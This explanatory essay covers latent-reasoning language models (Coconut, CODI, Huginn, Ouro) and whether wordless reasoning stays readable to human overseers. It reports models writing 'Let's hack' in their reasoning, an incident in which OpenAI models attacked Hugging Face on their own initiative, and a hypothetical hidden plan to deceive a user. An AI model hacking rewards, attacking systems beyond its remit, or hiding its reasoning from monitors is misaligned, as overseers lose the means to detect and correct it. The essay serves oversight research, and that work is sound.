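# Can AI reasoning that never passes through human language stay interpretable and human-like?

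## What does it mean for a model to reason without words?

Large language models are programs that continue text. When a problem is too hard to answer immediately, a model usually writes out intermediate steps in ordinary words before answering. Researchers call these steps its chain of thought. Some newer designs skip some of this writing and carry intermediate results forward as long lists of numbers, producing words only later.

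Whether people can understand a model's reasoning matters because developers oversee AI agents partly by reading what they write to themselves. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, points out that misbehaving models often say so in their reasoning, in phrases such as "Let's hack". In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford told Kahn (2026) that reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways to piece together what had happened. Kahn's article, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, covers the dispute that broke out in September 2026 after a press report that Astra does some of its reasoning without writing it down.

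In Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, the computer scientist Luke Zettlemoyer cautions that models learn their patterns of reasoning from text, which keeps their reasoning close to people's. He warns that a model working without words could drift into ways of reasoning that do not suit human thinking at all.

### One token's path through a transformer

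Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer, which processes tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, is a convenient example because its numbers are small and public. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its smallest version has 12 layers.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of 768 numbers learned in training, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The resulting lists then pass through the layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) formally describes each layer as two steps. First, attention compares the list at each position with the lists at that position and earlier ones, and mixes in information from those that match best. Then a small feed-forward network transforms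 the list at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the list instead of overwriting it, so results accumulate from layer to layer. The list at any one position and layer is called an activation, or hidden state.

At the top layer, the model uses only the hidden state at the last position to choose the next token. It turns that state into one score for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token, perhaps "Paris". That whole run is one forward pass. The model then adds "Paris" to the text, looks up its embedding and starts the next pass at the bottom layer.

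When a model picks a word, it loses much of the information in its hidden state. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes this as a collapse in which only the chosen word survives, even if the hidden state had represented several plausible next steps or real doubt about which one was right. For example, if the state slightly favored one method of solving an equation over another, the next pass starts with only the name of the chosen method.

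The rest is not entirely lost, because the model stores activations from earlier positions and attention can read them later. But Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that a layer can read only what lower layers produced at earlier positions. A result that first forms in layer 10 can help layers 11 and 12 at the next position, but it can't return to layer 1 to be processed again unless the model writes it down as a token.

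Every language model already computes without words inside each forward pass. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) finds a division within this computation between a small set of internal representations that a model is ready to put into words and a much larger volume of automatic processing. Since some computation is always non-verbal, the question that matters is whether a model must put the result of one step into words to pass it to the next.

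In latent reasoning, a model passes intermediate results on as activations, without having to put them into words. It can feed its final hidden state back in as the next input (a continuous thought, as in a system called Coconut), or run the same layers several times before it picks a token (recurrent depth, as in looped transformers).

### How much a token can carry

The usual argument for latent reasoning is that a hidden state has far more capacity than a token. In GPT-2, a choice among 50,257 tokens carries at most log₂ 50,257 bits, or about 15.6. The hidden state behind that choice is 768 numbers, which take 12,288 bits to store at 16 bits each, nearly 800 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same comparison for a state of 2,560 numbers and gets 40,960 bits against about 15, a ratio of about 2,700.

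These ratios compare the size of two containers. How much a model puts into the larger one is a separate matter. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a more careful formula for the capacity of *m* vectors:

*C* = *m* × *d*ₑff × log₂ *B*

Here *d*ₑff is the number of coordinates that carry independent information, and *B* is the number of values the model can distinguish on each. The storage figure for GPT-2 assumes that all 768 coordinates do so and that the model can distinguish all 65,536 values that 16 bits allow. If instead only 100 coordinates did, and the model could distinguish four values on each, the vector would carry 200 bits. That is about 13 times as much as a token, but far less than the storage figure.

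Few studies have measured how much information hidden states hold. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one attempt, using 262,144 sentences and Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. A second network compressed the hidden states into binary strings, which gave an estimate of their entropy, roughly the number of bits needed to tell them apart. The estimate rose as the model read more of a text and then levelled off, which happened later in the text for deeper layers. Each layer therefore seems to have a practical limit on how much information it holds. The exact limit measured depends on the compressing network, though, and a difference between two states adds to the entropy even if no later layer uses it. *Reflections on Neuralese*, an essay on the safety of latent reasoning, also makes the GPT-2 comparison and warns against expecting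 the theoretical ratio in practice.

The bit counts do not show that an ordinary transformer can recompute its hidden state entirely from its weights (the numbers that training sets) and the text so far. Discarding the state therefore loses computation but no information about the problem. Wang and colleagues describe the loss this way, saying that the model must either use tokens to describe its state or recompute that state at every position. About 790 tokens, roughly a page of print, have the same nominal capacity as one GPT-2 vector, so conveying the state in text is slow but possible.

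### Serial depth, and why models write things down

Capacity is only half of the case. The other half concerns how many steps a computation can take in a row.

The serial depth of a task is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Adding a thousand numbers takes only ten rounds if helpers add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. A treasure hunt in which each note gives the location of the next can't be divided this way, so a thousand helpers would be no faster than one. Within one forward pass, a transformer can do an enormous number of calculations in parallel but very few in sequence, because results can only move up through a limited number of layers.

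Writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer solve problems that it can't solve in a single pass. Li and colleagues proved that, without a chain of thought, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰. These are problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. With *T* written steps, such a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve. Roughly, each token can record the output of one gate, which the model can then use in later passes.

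They also trained transformers on four tasks. One, modular addition, can be split into parts that run in parallel, and shallow models learned it. The other three seem to require serial work, such as keeping track of five cups through a long series of shuffles. Models that wrote out their steps succeeded at these once their depth passed a small threshold, while models that didn't either needed many layers or failed. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) reports that a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length (about ten steps for 1,000 tokens) adds little power, while a number proportional to the length (a thousand steps for the same input) adds much more.

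Theorems of this kind concern what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, not whether training will find that setting, and parts of them rest on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists believe. Still, they fit the experiments, and they explain why a chain of thought helps the model reason as well as showing its reasoning to readers. Korbak and colleagues call it working memory. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to the notes a person jots down during a hard maths problem.

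Korbak and colleagues separate two reasons why a model might write out its reasoning. The task may be too hard to do otherwise, or the model may do so from habit, as when it could multiply two small numbers in a single pass but writes out the working anyway. Oversight that relies on habit is weaker, since a habit can change. When a task does require written reasoning, some of the information has to pass through the text, but the model could in principle give the words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models do not do this by default, because their initial training on human language leaves them inclined to use words much as people do.

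*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns the idea into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation that a model can carry out without passing through a step that people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the network into elementary operations that each combine at most two numbers, then count the operations along the longest path. Adding four numbers, for example, takes two steps. Counting layers would be too crude because designers draw layer boundaries differently.

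For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, this gives an upper bound of 4,490 steps for the smallest version measured and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps for the smallest model. But if the model uses continuous thoughts that nobody can read, the bound grows in proportion to their number, so a hundred of them would raise it for the smallest model from about 4,500 steps to about 450,000.

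A model's opaque depth therefore depends on whether people can read its intermediate states. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them over repeated passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the matching ordinary model if its intermediate state counts as unreadable, and 1.1 times if it counts as readable.

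Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a step is a readable break in the model's reasoning. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the reasoning from that step alone. The other is to ask what training shaped the step to do, on the view that a step trained to imitate human writing will probably make sense to humans. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) turns the second into a firmer rule. A step counts as a readable break if the model first learned to produce human-understandable output there, and nobody has since added outputs of another kind or modified the model to treat its words as code for something else.

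A developer can apply the rule before training starts, but it still counts a chain of thought as readable after further training has turned it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues find that, among models with public weights, depth by this measure mostly follows the number of layers and has risen slowly in recent years. They expect some latent-reasoning designs to increase it greatly.

Latent reasoning doesn't necessarily lengthen the whole chain of computation. Wang and colleagues use a design that feeds the top hidden state back to the bottom alongside each token. They note that running *T* tokens through *L* layers takes about *T* × *L* serial steps with or without this feedback, but the feedback lets part of the chain run from end to end without passing through words.

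### Three properties in one question

Whether wordless reasoning stays "interpretable and human-like" is at least two questions, and the concern about safety adds a third. Reasoning is interpretable if a person can describe its steps correctly, with or without tools. It is human-like if it proceeds the way human reasoning does. The safety question is whether it serves aims that people endorse.

A hospital might use software to decide the order in which eight patients have surgery. One program tries all 40,320 possible orders, works out the billing for each and picks the most lucrative. Its log records every sum, so anyone can follow it, but no human scheduler works like that and the hospital would be appalled by its aim. A second program reasons as a corrupt clerk would, remembering who complained last time and moving friends up the list, but it does so in activations that nobody can decode.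 A third ranks the patients by medical need, as the hospital wants, but uses a calculation over thousands of quantities at once that resembles nothing people do and that nobody can follow.

Human-like reasoning includes lying, rationalising and favouritism, so a model that thinks as people do could still have bad aims, just as a corrupt clerk does. Its reasoning may be easier to read, since people are practised at following human trains of thought. A hospital's program might instead have the aims the hospital wanted but reason in a way that nobody can read, so the hospital could check those aims only by watching results.

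In practice, oversight often relies on less than a full understanding of a model's reasoning. A model is monitorable if its reasoning lets an observer predict or detect particular things about its behaviour, such as whether it plans to cheat. An observer might detect that plan without being able to follow the mathematics around it. The written reasoning can also be incomplete. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves things out, but defend it as one useful layer of safety among several. Faithfulness is a stricter standard, which requires an explanation to state what actually caused the output.

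### Where the word "neuralese" comes from

Much of the public argument calls all this "neuralese". Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) proposed the name in *Translating Neuralese* for something rather different, the improvised code in which cooperating agents send each other messages. In one of their games, two cars must cross an intersection without seeing each other. Each car's network sends the other a vector of numbers at every step, and training shapes the vectors in whatever way helps both cars get across. An observer who sees the vectors cannot tell whether they encode the cars' exact coordinates or only signal when the cars enter and leave the crossing.

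They also set out to translate it, on the principle that two messages mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation. They used a small example to show why matching the listener's actions isn't enough. A language's only words for shapes are "few sides" and "many sides", and a listener must pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. Calling a hexagon "few sides" can get the listener to pull the right lever while giving them a false belief about the shape.

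Since then, the word "neuralese" has come to refer to messages a model passes to itself, rather than messages between agents. *Reflections on Neuralese* links this use to the 2017 work. It warns that the agents in that work were cooperating, and that a method for recovering a message's context would give the same translation for a plan to write secure code faithfully and a plan to deceive the user while writing it.

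The term "neuralese" does not yet have a settled meaning. *What is neuralese?* uses it only for cases where a model passes numbers instead of English from one pass to the next. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes a description that links neuralese to memory and compares today's models to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing everything down. Hashim uses the term more loosely, for any reasoning that AIs do "in their heads" in a form people cannot reliably follow. Looped transformers fall between these uses, because they repeat their layers without producing text but still pick a token at the end of each pass. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka suggests thinking of a looped transformer as a bigger model that uses the same weights more than once.

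## How do models that reason in latent space work?

The two main forms of latent reasoning are continuous thoughts, which replace written tokens, and looped layers, which add computation before each token.

### Coconut: a hidden state as the next input

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (December 2024). They built it from GPT-2. They argued that most tokens in written reasoning only keep the sentences fluent while a few require difficult planning, yet a model spends nearly the same computation on each.

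Coconut makes one change to the usual cycle. When a model writes normally, its input at the next position is the embedding of the token it has just picked:

*input*ₜ₊₁ = *e*(*x*ₜ₊₁)

In latent mode it picks no token, and the next input is the hidden state from the top layer:

*input*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ

GPT-2 can take a hidden state as input in place of a word embedding because both are lists of 768 numbers. A special marker after the question starts latent mode. The model's hidden state at that marker becomes the first continuous thought, which passes through all 12 layers to produce the second, and so on. The model can attend to earlier thoughts just as it attends to earlier words.

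The model needs a second marker to return to text. Hao and colleagues tried training a small classifier to decide when to insert it, and also inserting it after a fixed number of thoughts. The two methods worked about equally well, so they used the fixed number. The version they tested therefore uses the same number of thoughts on every problem of a given type.

GPT-2 was not pretrained to take hidden states as input, so it has to be trained to use them. Hao and colleagues did this in stages, starting from worked solutions. For a problem with the three-step solution 10 ÷ 5 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4, 6 × 4 = 24, the model first learns to write all three steps and the answer. In the next stage, two continuous thoughts replace the first step, and the model still has to write the other two steps. Then four thoughts replace the first two steps, and then six replace all three. For school mathematics, a last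 stage keeps the six thoughts and removes any remaining written steps, which covers solutions with more than three steps.

Training scores the model only on the text that remains, so the model learns continuous thoughts that make the later text easier to predict. These thoughts do not have to encode the steps they replaced. Hao and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the model may find better representations of a step than human language offers. However, this training also does not directly encourage the thoughts to be readable.

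### What Coconut's results showed

The best-known result comes from ProsQA, a planning test that Hao and colleagues created. Each problem gives many statements about invented categories, such as "every yumpus is a rempus", and asks which category a character such as Alex belongs to. The model has to find a chain of statements that leads from Alex to the right category, among many that lead elsewhere. Coconut got 97.0% of the problems right, compared with 77.5% for a GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning. Coconut also used 14.2 tokens per problem instead of 49.4, counting each continuous thought as a token.

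On GSM8k, a standard set of school math word problems, a model that wrote out its reasoning solved 42.9% of the problems and Coconut solved 34.1%. Coconut still did far better than a model trained to answer immediately, and it used about a third as many tokens as the model that wrote out its reasoning.

Hao and colleagues attribute the planning result to a search along several paths at once. Their own control experiments leave room for a simpler explanation:

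| How GPT-2 was trained | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with identical filler tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the deleted steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Continuous thoughts from the start, without stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Question and answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |

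On ProsQA, the model keeps nearly the whole gain without any continuous thoughts, because most of it comes from removing the written steps in stages during training. The thoughts themselves help more on GSM8k, where they add 10 points over filler tokens trained with the same stages. Without the stages, they are no better than answering immediately. In these 2024 experiments, continuous thoughts helped a small model do arithmetic, but only when written solutions had guided its training, and they helped less than writing out the steps.

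### CODI: learning from a written solution

When a model is trained in stages, it can forget at one stage what it learned at the previous one. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the stages with distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to match the internal states or outputs of another (the teacher). CODI uses a single network for both roles. As the teacher, it learns to write out the full solution and the answer. As the student, it gets only the question, produces six continuous thoughts and then answers.

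Training adds up three penalties:

*L* = *α* *L*(teacher) + *β* *L*(student) + *γ* *L*(distance)

The teacher and student terms penalize wrong text. The distance term compares the teacher's and student's hidden states at one position, the colon in "The answer is:". The model predicts the first token of its answer from that position, so whatever the reasoning contributed has to be in the hidden states there. Shen and colleagues argue that a written solution shifts those states. The student learns to produce the same shift using its six thoughts. The distance term changes only the student's side, so the teacher's states remain based on the written reasoning.

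Shen and colleagues delete the last written step from the training solutions. Otherwise, the teacher could copy the result from that step into the colon's hidden state, and the student would imitate the copied number but learn little about how to get it.

With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8k, compared with 44.1% for written reasoning, and ran 2.7 times as fast. When the written solutions used full sentences, CODI was 5.9 times as fast. The accuracy gap was larger with Llama 3.2-1B, where CODI scored 55.6% and written reasoning scored 61.6%.

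That shortfall grew with model size. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, compared methods at three sizes and found CODI less than a point behind written reasoning on GPT-2 but nearly 11 points behind on a model with 3 billion parameters (weights). A successor, SIM-CoT, was still 9 points behind at that size. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that has to reconstruct each written step from the matching thought, whereas CODI leaves the individual thoughts unsupervised (*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, 2026). The method that nearly closed the gap used ideas from looped models.

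### Huginn: the same four layers, over and over

Huginn is a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has only eight distinct layers. Two opening layers turn the text into a set of vectors, *e*. Four core layers then update a hidden state, *s*, as many times as the user wants:

*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁), for *i* = 1 to *r*

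Two final layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token. With *r* loops, the total depth is 4 + 4*r* layers, so Huginn is 8 layers deep with one loop, 104 with 25 loops and 132 with 32.

The core layers receive the text again on every loop. Geiping and colleagues compare this to a calculation that repeatedly improves a guess, where each step needs both the current guess and the original data. Huginn's first guess is a set of random numbers, which helps the loop settle on the same result whatever values it starts from.

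During training, Huginn ran a random number of loops on each batch of text, 32 on average and occasionally many more. This prepared it to work with different numbers of loops. To keep memory use constant, training adjusted the core layers using only the last eight loops.

A user can fix the number of loops or let Huginn stop when another loop barely changes its predictions. In the second case, Huginn compares its next-token probabilities after each loop with those from the loop before, using a standard measure of difference called KL divergence. If the difference is below 0.0005, it writes the token and moves on. Geiping and colleagues did not train Huginn to stop this way, but doing so lowered its score on a conversation benchmark only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56. Questions about moral scenarios took an average of 3.5 more loops than high-school mathematics questions.

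Huginn's results depended heavily on looping. With one loop, it solved none of the GSM8k problems. With 32, it solved 34.8% under strict marking, or 42.1% if the marker accepted answers in the wrong format. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that went through the core layers only once. After both models had trained on the same 180 billion tokens, the looped model scored five times as high on GSM8k (9.0% against 1.8%), but only about a tenth higher on a test of recalling scientific facts (80.6% against 73.2%). The comparison does not control for computation, since the looped model did many times more of it on each token.

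On most standard tests, Huginn did about as well as OLMo-7B, an open model from 2024 with twice as many parameters, and it did much better in mathematics. It was far behind OLMo-2, which scored about 67% on GSM8k. Geiping and colleagues had only enough computing time for one full training run, on a largely untested mixture of data, so Huginn's absolute scores are weak evidence of how good a looped model can be.

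Huginn was writing out its steps as well as looping when it got the GSM8k scores above. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) suppressed the written steps and ran more loops instead, but accuracy stayed well below what Huginn reaches with written steps. The loops helped when combined with written reasoning but could not replace it.

### Ouro: looping the whole model

Ouro, from ByteDance and several universities, brought looping much closer to the scale of commercial models. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two versions, one with 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and one with 2.6 billion in 48. Both were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as much text as Huginn was trained on. Both run their entire stack of layers four times, so each token passes through 192 layers in the larger version. Unlike Huginn, Ouro takes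 in the text only at the start. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) calls this a carry loop, because everything after the first pass depends on the state carried forward, and calls Huginn's design a re-read loop.

Ouro learns when to stop looping. After each loop, a small component called an exit gate outputs the probability of stopping there if the model hasn't already stopped. The model takes its answer from the first loop at which the cumulative probability of stopping passes a threshold. If the gate outputs 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 after the first three loops, the cumulative probability is 0.1 after the first loop, 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37 after the second, and 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.685 after the third. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would take its answer from the third loop.

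Without a correction, such a gate tends to choose the last loop every time, because later loops usually predict a little better and so get more of the training, which improves them further. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues rewarded the gate for spreading its choices across the loops. They then froze the rest of the model and trained the gate alone to continue only when another loop would improve the prediction. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model got about 66% right using an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67% using all four.

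The smaller Ouro scored 78.9% on GSM8k, compared with 72.9% for Qwen3-4B, a conventional model with nearly three times as many parameters, but it scored lower than Qwen3-4B on MMLU. A version of the larger Ouro with extra training on written reasoning scored 76.4% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.3% for Qwen3-8B. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics exam, it scored 50.3%, below Qwen3-8B's 66.7%.

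Four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much arithmetic as one pass through 10 billion, so matching an 8-billion-parameter model this way saves memory but not computation. The models also learned from different data, so the scores don't show how much of the benefit came from looping.

Zhu and colleagues trained tiny models on nested arithmetic with no room for written steps. On the hardest version, a model with three layers run once got 11% right. A model that looped, running the same three layers four times, got 92%, while one with twelve different layers got 35% with the same amount of computation. Looping did not help models memorize facts, however. They stored about two bits per parameter with or without it. Looping thus seems to make a model better at combining the information it has stored, without increasing how much it can store.

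*Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, highlights a similar split in the results of *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025). A 12-layer model run twice scored 34.3% on mathematical word problems, against 29.3% for a standard 24-layer model, but was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. A model with only four layers, run six times, did worse at mathematics than one with 24 different layers. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* also found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of depth, so each doubling of the number of loops improved accuracy by about the same amount.

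### Latent overthinking

More loops can also make answers worse. *LoopMTP* (2026) describes latent overthinking, in which a model has the right prediction after an early pass but later passes change it to a wrong one.

*Think-at-Hard* (2025) tested models that could make a second pass on each token. It compared ordinary looping with an ideal policy that allowed the second pass only on tokens that a reference model got wrong on its first attempt. The policy skipped the second pass on 81% to 88% of tokens and raised accuracy by 2.1%. No working system could apply this policy, because it requires knowing the correct token in advance, but the result shows that much of the extra computation in ordinary looping was useless and some was harmful.

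Accuracy drops more when a model loops more times than it did in training. The larger Ouro model with reasoning training fell from 76.4% on OlympiadBench at four loops to 39.3% at eight, while its counterpart without that training fell only from 74.6% to 72.2% on MMLU. One likely reason for the difference is that MMLU needs only a single choice, while a competition problem needs a long written solution in which any bad token can make the rest wrong.

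Huginn performed better at high loop counts, probably because its training used random numbers of loops. A version made by averaging several late checkpoints scored 47.2% on GSM8k at 64 loops. But training occasionally included loop counts in that range, so the result isn't evidence that a model can loop indefinitely.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. *LoopMTP* trains the loops to predict several future tokens, so that later passes have distinct work to do. In *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026), a leading language model inspects a looped model's weights, diagnoses why its accuracy drops past the trained depth, and edits the part that turns hidden states into output.

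### Looped models in 2026

Developers have mostly settled on a few loops. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026, runs 22 layers twice. According to Raschka, its developers found that a third pass could improve the model slightly but made training slower and less stable. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) notes that looped mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, also tend to use two loops. Its method, LOOM, keeps such models stable for longer by combining several fixes, including feeding the original text back in and scaling down what each loop adds. Predictions improved up to four loops, then levelled off at five and six. The largest version had about 1.7 billion parameters.

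Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass a check, has also improved. Zhu and colleagues got no significant gain from it with Ouro, partly because the fast software for generating practice answers is built for models that use the same number of layers for every token. Le and colleagues report that a later method, RLTT, did produce a gain by applying the reward to the predictions from every loop. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, Ouro scored 86.0% with RLTT and 71.6% with a standard method that rewards only the last loop.

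Fan and colleagues combined looping with continuous thoughts in LOTUS, which nearly closed the gap that had opened behind CODI. LOTUS places 150 blank positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25, and runs the model over all of them together for six loops. In training, each position has to predict one token of the written solution, and each block covers one step. In use, the model goes straight to the answer without writing those tokens.

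With 3 billion parameters, LOTUS scored 70.0% on GSM8k, compared with 71.5% for written reasoning, and reasoned 2.5 times as fast. With solutions in full sentences, the scores were 68.1% and 68.4%, and the speed advantage grew to 6.9 times. Coconut had a wider gap, scoring 34% against 43% for written reasoning. LOTUS still needs written solutions to learn from, though, and matching one block to each step is easy in school problems with six steps or fewer.

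### What a reader can still see

Huginn and Ouro write out a chain of thought much like any other model's, because each forward pass ends in a token. Their loops add hidden computation between tokens. Coconut, CODI and LOTUS can do all of their reasoning between the question and the answer without writing any of it out.

Yet Huginn and the larger Ouro do more consecutive work out of sight than Coconut did with six thoughts:

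| Model | Distinct layers | What repeats | Layers in sequence before the next written token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut on GPT-2, six thoughts | 12 | The whole model, once per thought | 84 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | The whole stack, twice | 44 |
| Huginn, 32 loops | 8 | The middle four layers | 132 |
| Ouro, larger version | 48 | The whole stack, four times | 192 |

Ouro must output a word after 192 layers, however hard the problem is. But a continuous-thought model can add more thoughts before it outputs a word, and each thought adds 12 layers if the model is built on GPT-2. A hundred thoughts would make a chain of about 1,200 layers with no word in it.

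A looped model's text may still become less informative. Raschka, writing about reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped model, points out that reusing layers does not by itself suppress a chain of thought. But a model that gets more done in each pass may need to write fewer intermediate steps. He adds that making an ordinary model bigger would have the same effect.

Some designs fall between the two families. Huginn normally starts each token's loops from random numbers, but Geiping and colleagues found that it could start from the previous token's final state instead, which saved one or two loops. It then passes a hidden state from token to token, as Coconut does, while still writing every token. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes building this into the model. Its 48 decoder layers carry their state across the entire text, so after 1,000 tokens the state has passed through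 an unbroken chain of 48,000 layers. Zhang has not yet shown that this design reasons better. A reader would still see a full chain of thought from such a model, but the hidden state would also carry information from one step to the next.

### What developers gain, and what it costs

Continuous thoughts save time because the model needs fewer passes to reach an answer. Six thoughts take six passes, while a solution in full sentences might take a hundred or more, one for each token. Looping saves memory because it makes a model deeper without adding weights. The benefit is clearest on small devices. Le and colleagues cite a model with 125 million parameters that ran each of its 30 layers twice on an iPhone 13. This took 16.0 milliseconds, compared with 15.6 for running them once and 29.0 for a model with 60 different layers. The second run through each layer raised the average score on tests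 of common sense from 46.3% to 47.0%.

Looped models also have an advantage in training data. Huginn learned to use its loops from ordinary text, whereas Coconut, CODI and LOTUS needed worked solutions.

The main obstacle for continuous thoughts is that training is sequential. When a model trains on a written solution, all the words are known in advance, so it can learn to predict them all in a single parallel pass. But it can't compute a continuous thought until it has computed the one before it, so Coconut needs *n* + 1 passes in a row to train on *n* thoughts. That is manageable for six thoughts, but today's reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. LOTUS avoids this by refining all its positions together, but it has to fix their number beforehand.

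Looped models can train on all positions in parallel, but each position takes more computation. *Solve the Loop* (2026) notes that training Huginn took about as much arithmetic as training a conventional model ten times its size. Looping also slows generation. In figures that Le and colleagues collected, Huginn produced 726 tokens a second with 8 loops and 201 with 32.

A looped model's memory savings can disappear when it runs. Attention reads stored activations from earlier tokens, and a looped model normally stores a separate set for every loop. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) warns that this makes many loops impractical on devices with little memory. Zhu and colleagues found a partial solution. While generating text, Ouro could keep only the activations from its fourth loop and score 78.85% on GSM8k, compared with 78.92% when it kept those from every loop. Keeping only the first loop's activations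 cut the score to 18.7%. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing activations between their model's two passes and got a worse model.

Stopping early often doesn't make a model faster yet, though it should. Le and colleagues report that the released Ouro code runs all four loops even when the gate has chosen an earlier one, so the gate's choice affects the answer but saves no time. But Mixture-of-Recursions, a design in which a small router decides how many loops each token gets, beat a conventional model by 0.6 points with about three-quarters as much computation.

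Training can also become unstable when a model uses many loops. Geiping and colleagues had two failed training runs before Huginn worked. In one, the hidden states for all the tokens in a text became nearly identical. In the other, the model learned not to use the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. Ouro began training with eight loops but ended up with four because of sudden jumps in its error rate. Small disturbances can grow each time they pass through the same weights, and every change to those weights affects all the loops at once.

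These problems help explain why published models have not become steadily deeper. Huginn, from February 2025, is still the deepest looped model in the research literature, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026).

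## Does training on human text make a model reason as people do?

In an April 2025 Quanta Magazine article on Coconut and Huginn, Luke Zettlemoyer, who had worked on neither, expressed caution about reasoning without words. The reporter paraphrased him as saying that learning from text ensures that models reason as humans do. In a direct quote, he said a continuous space could allow "all kinds of possibilities that aren't actually going to be helpful", a concern as much about usefulness as about strangeness. He also thought a new type of reasoning had a chance of being a "big game changer".

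The reporter's version makes the bolder claim, and it can be called the inheritance argument. It has three premises:

1. Text records how people reason.
2. A model that learns to continue text learns the patterns of reasoning recorded there.
3. A model that has to reason in words keeps to those patterns.

If all three hold, a model that reasons in words reasons as people do, and it would lose something that keeps it human-like if it stopped using words.

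### What the weights keep and what the words enforce

Human text can shape a model's reasoning through training, which sets the model's weights. When a model reasons in text, it also has to turn each intermediate result into a token, which limits what it can pass from one step to the next. Reasoning in activations removes that limit, but the influence of training remains.

A pupil who learns long division has to show her working. Twenty years later she divides in her head and nobody checks the steps. She probably still uses roughly the method she was taught, but she may also have picked up a few shortcuts that no teacher showed her.

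Coconut started with the weights of GPT-2, which had learned from human text, and Huginn and Ouro learned from text from the beginning. All three therefore have whatever human habits of reasoning a model's weights can pick up from text. But Coconut's training didn't directly push its continuous thoughts to follow a human pattern. Shibo Hao, who led the work on Coconut, told Quanta Magazine he suspects it would do better if it had trained in latent reasoning from the start. Such a model would have fewer habits left over from writing, although it would still learn to predict text written by people.

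Weights can also change after a model has finished learning from text. *Gradient updates for alignment may not map onto model's reasoning*, an opinion post, argues that a model optimizing a private code would drift until its concepts no longer overlapped with human ones, and that human feedback would then no longer correspond to the structures the model reasons with. The post offers no experiment showing that this happens or how much training it would take.

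### Do people reason in words?

The premise that text records human reasoning would be safest if people reasoned in language, as many philosophers and linguists have thought. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue against this view in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, using evidence from brain scans and brain damage.

In the scanning studies, researchers first locate a person's language network, a set of areas in the left hemisphere that respond to speech, writing and sign language. They typically do this by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while the person reads lists of made-up words. The network stays largely quiet when the same person then does arithmetic, formal logic or memory tasks, reads computer code, or works out what someone else believes. Other areas become active instead, including the multiple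 demand network, which responds to many kinds of difficult task.

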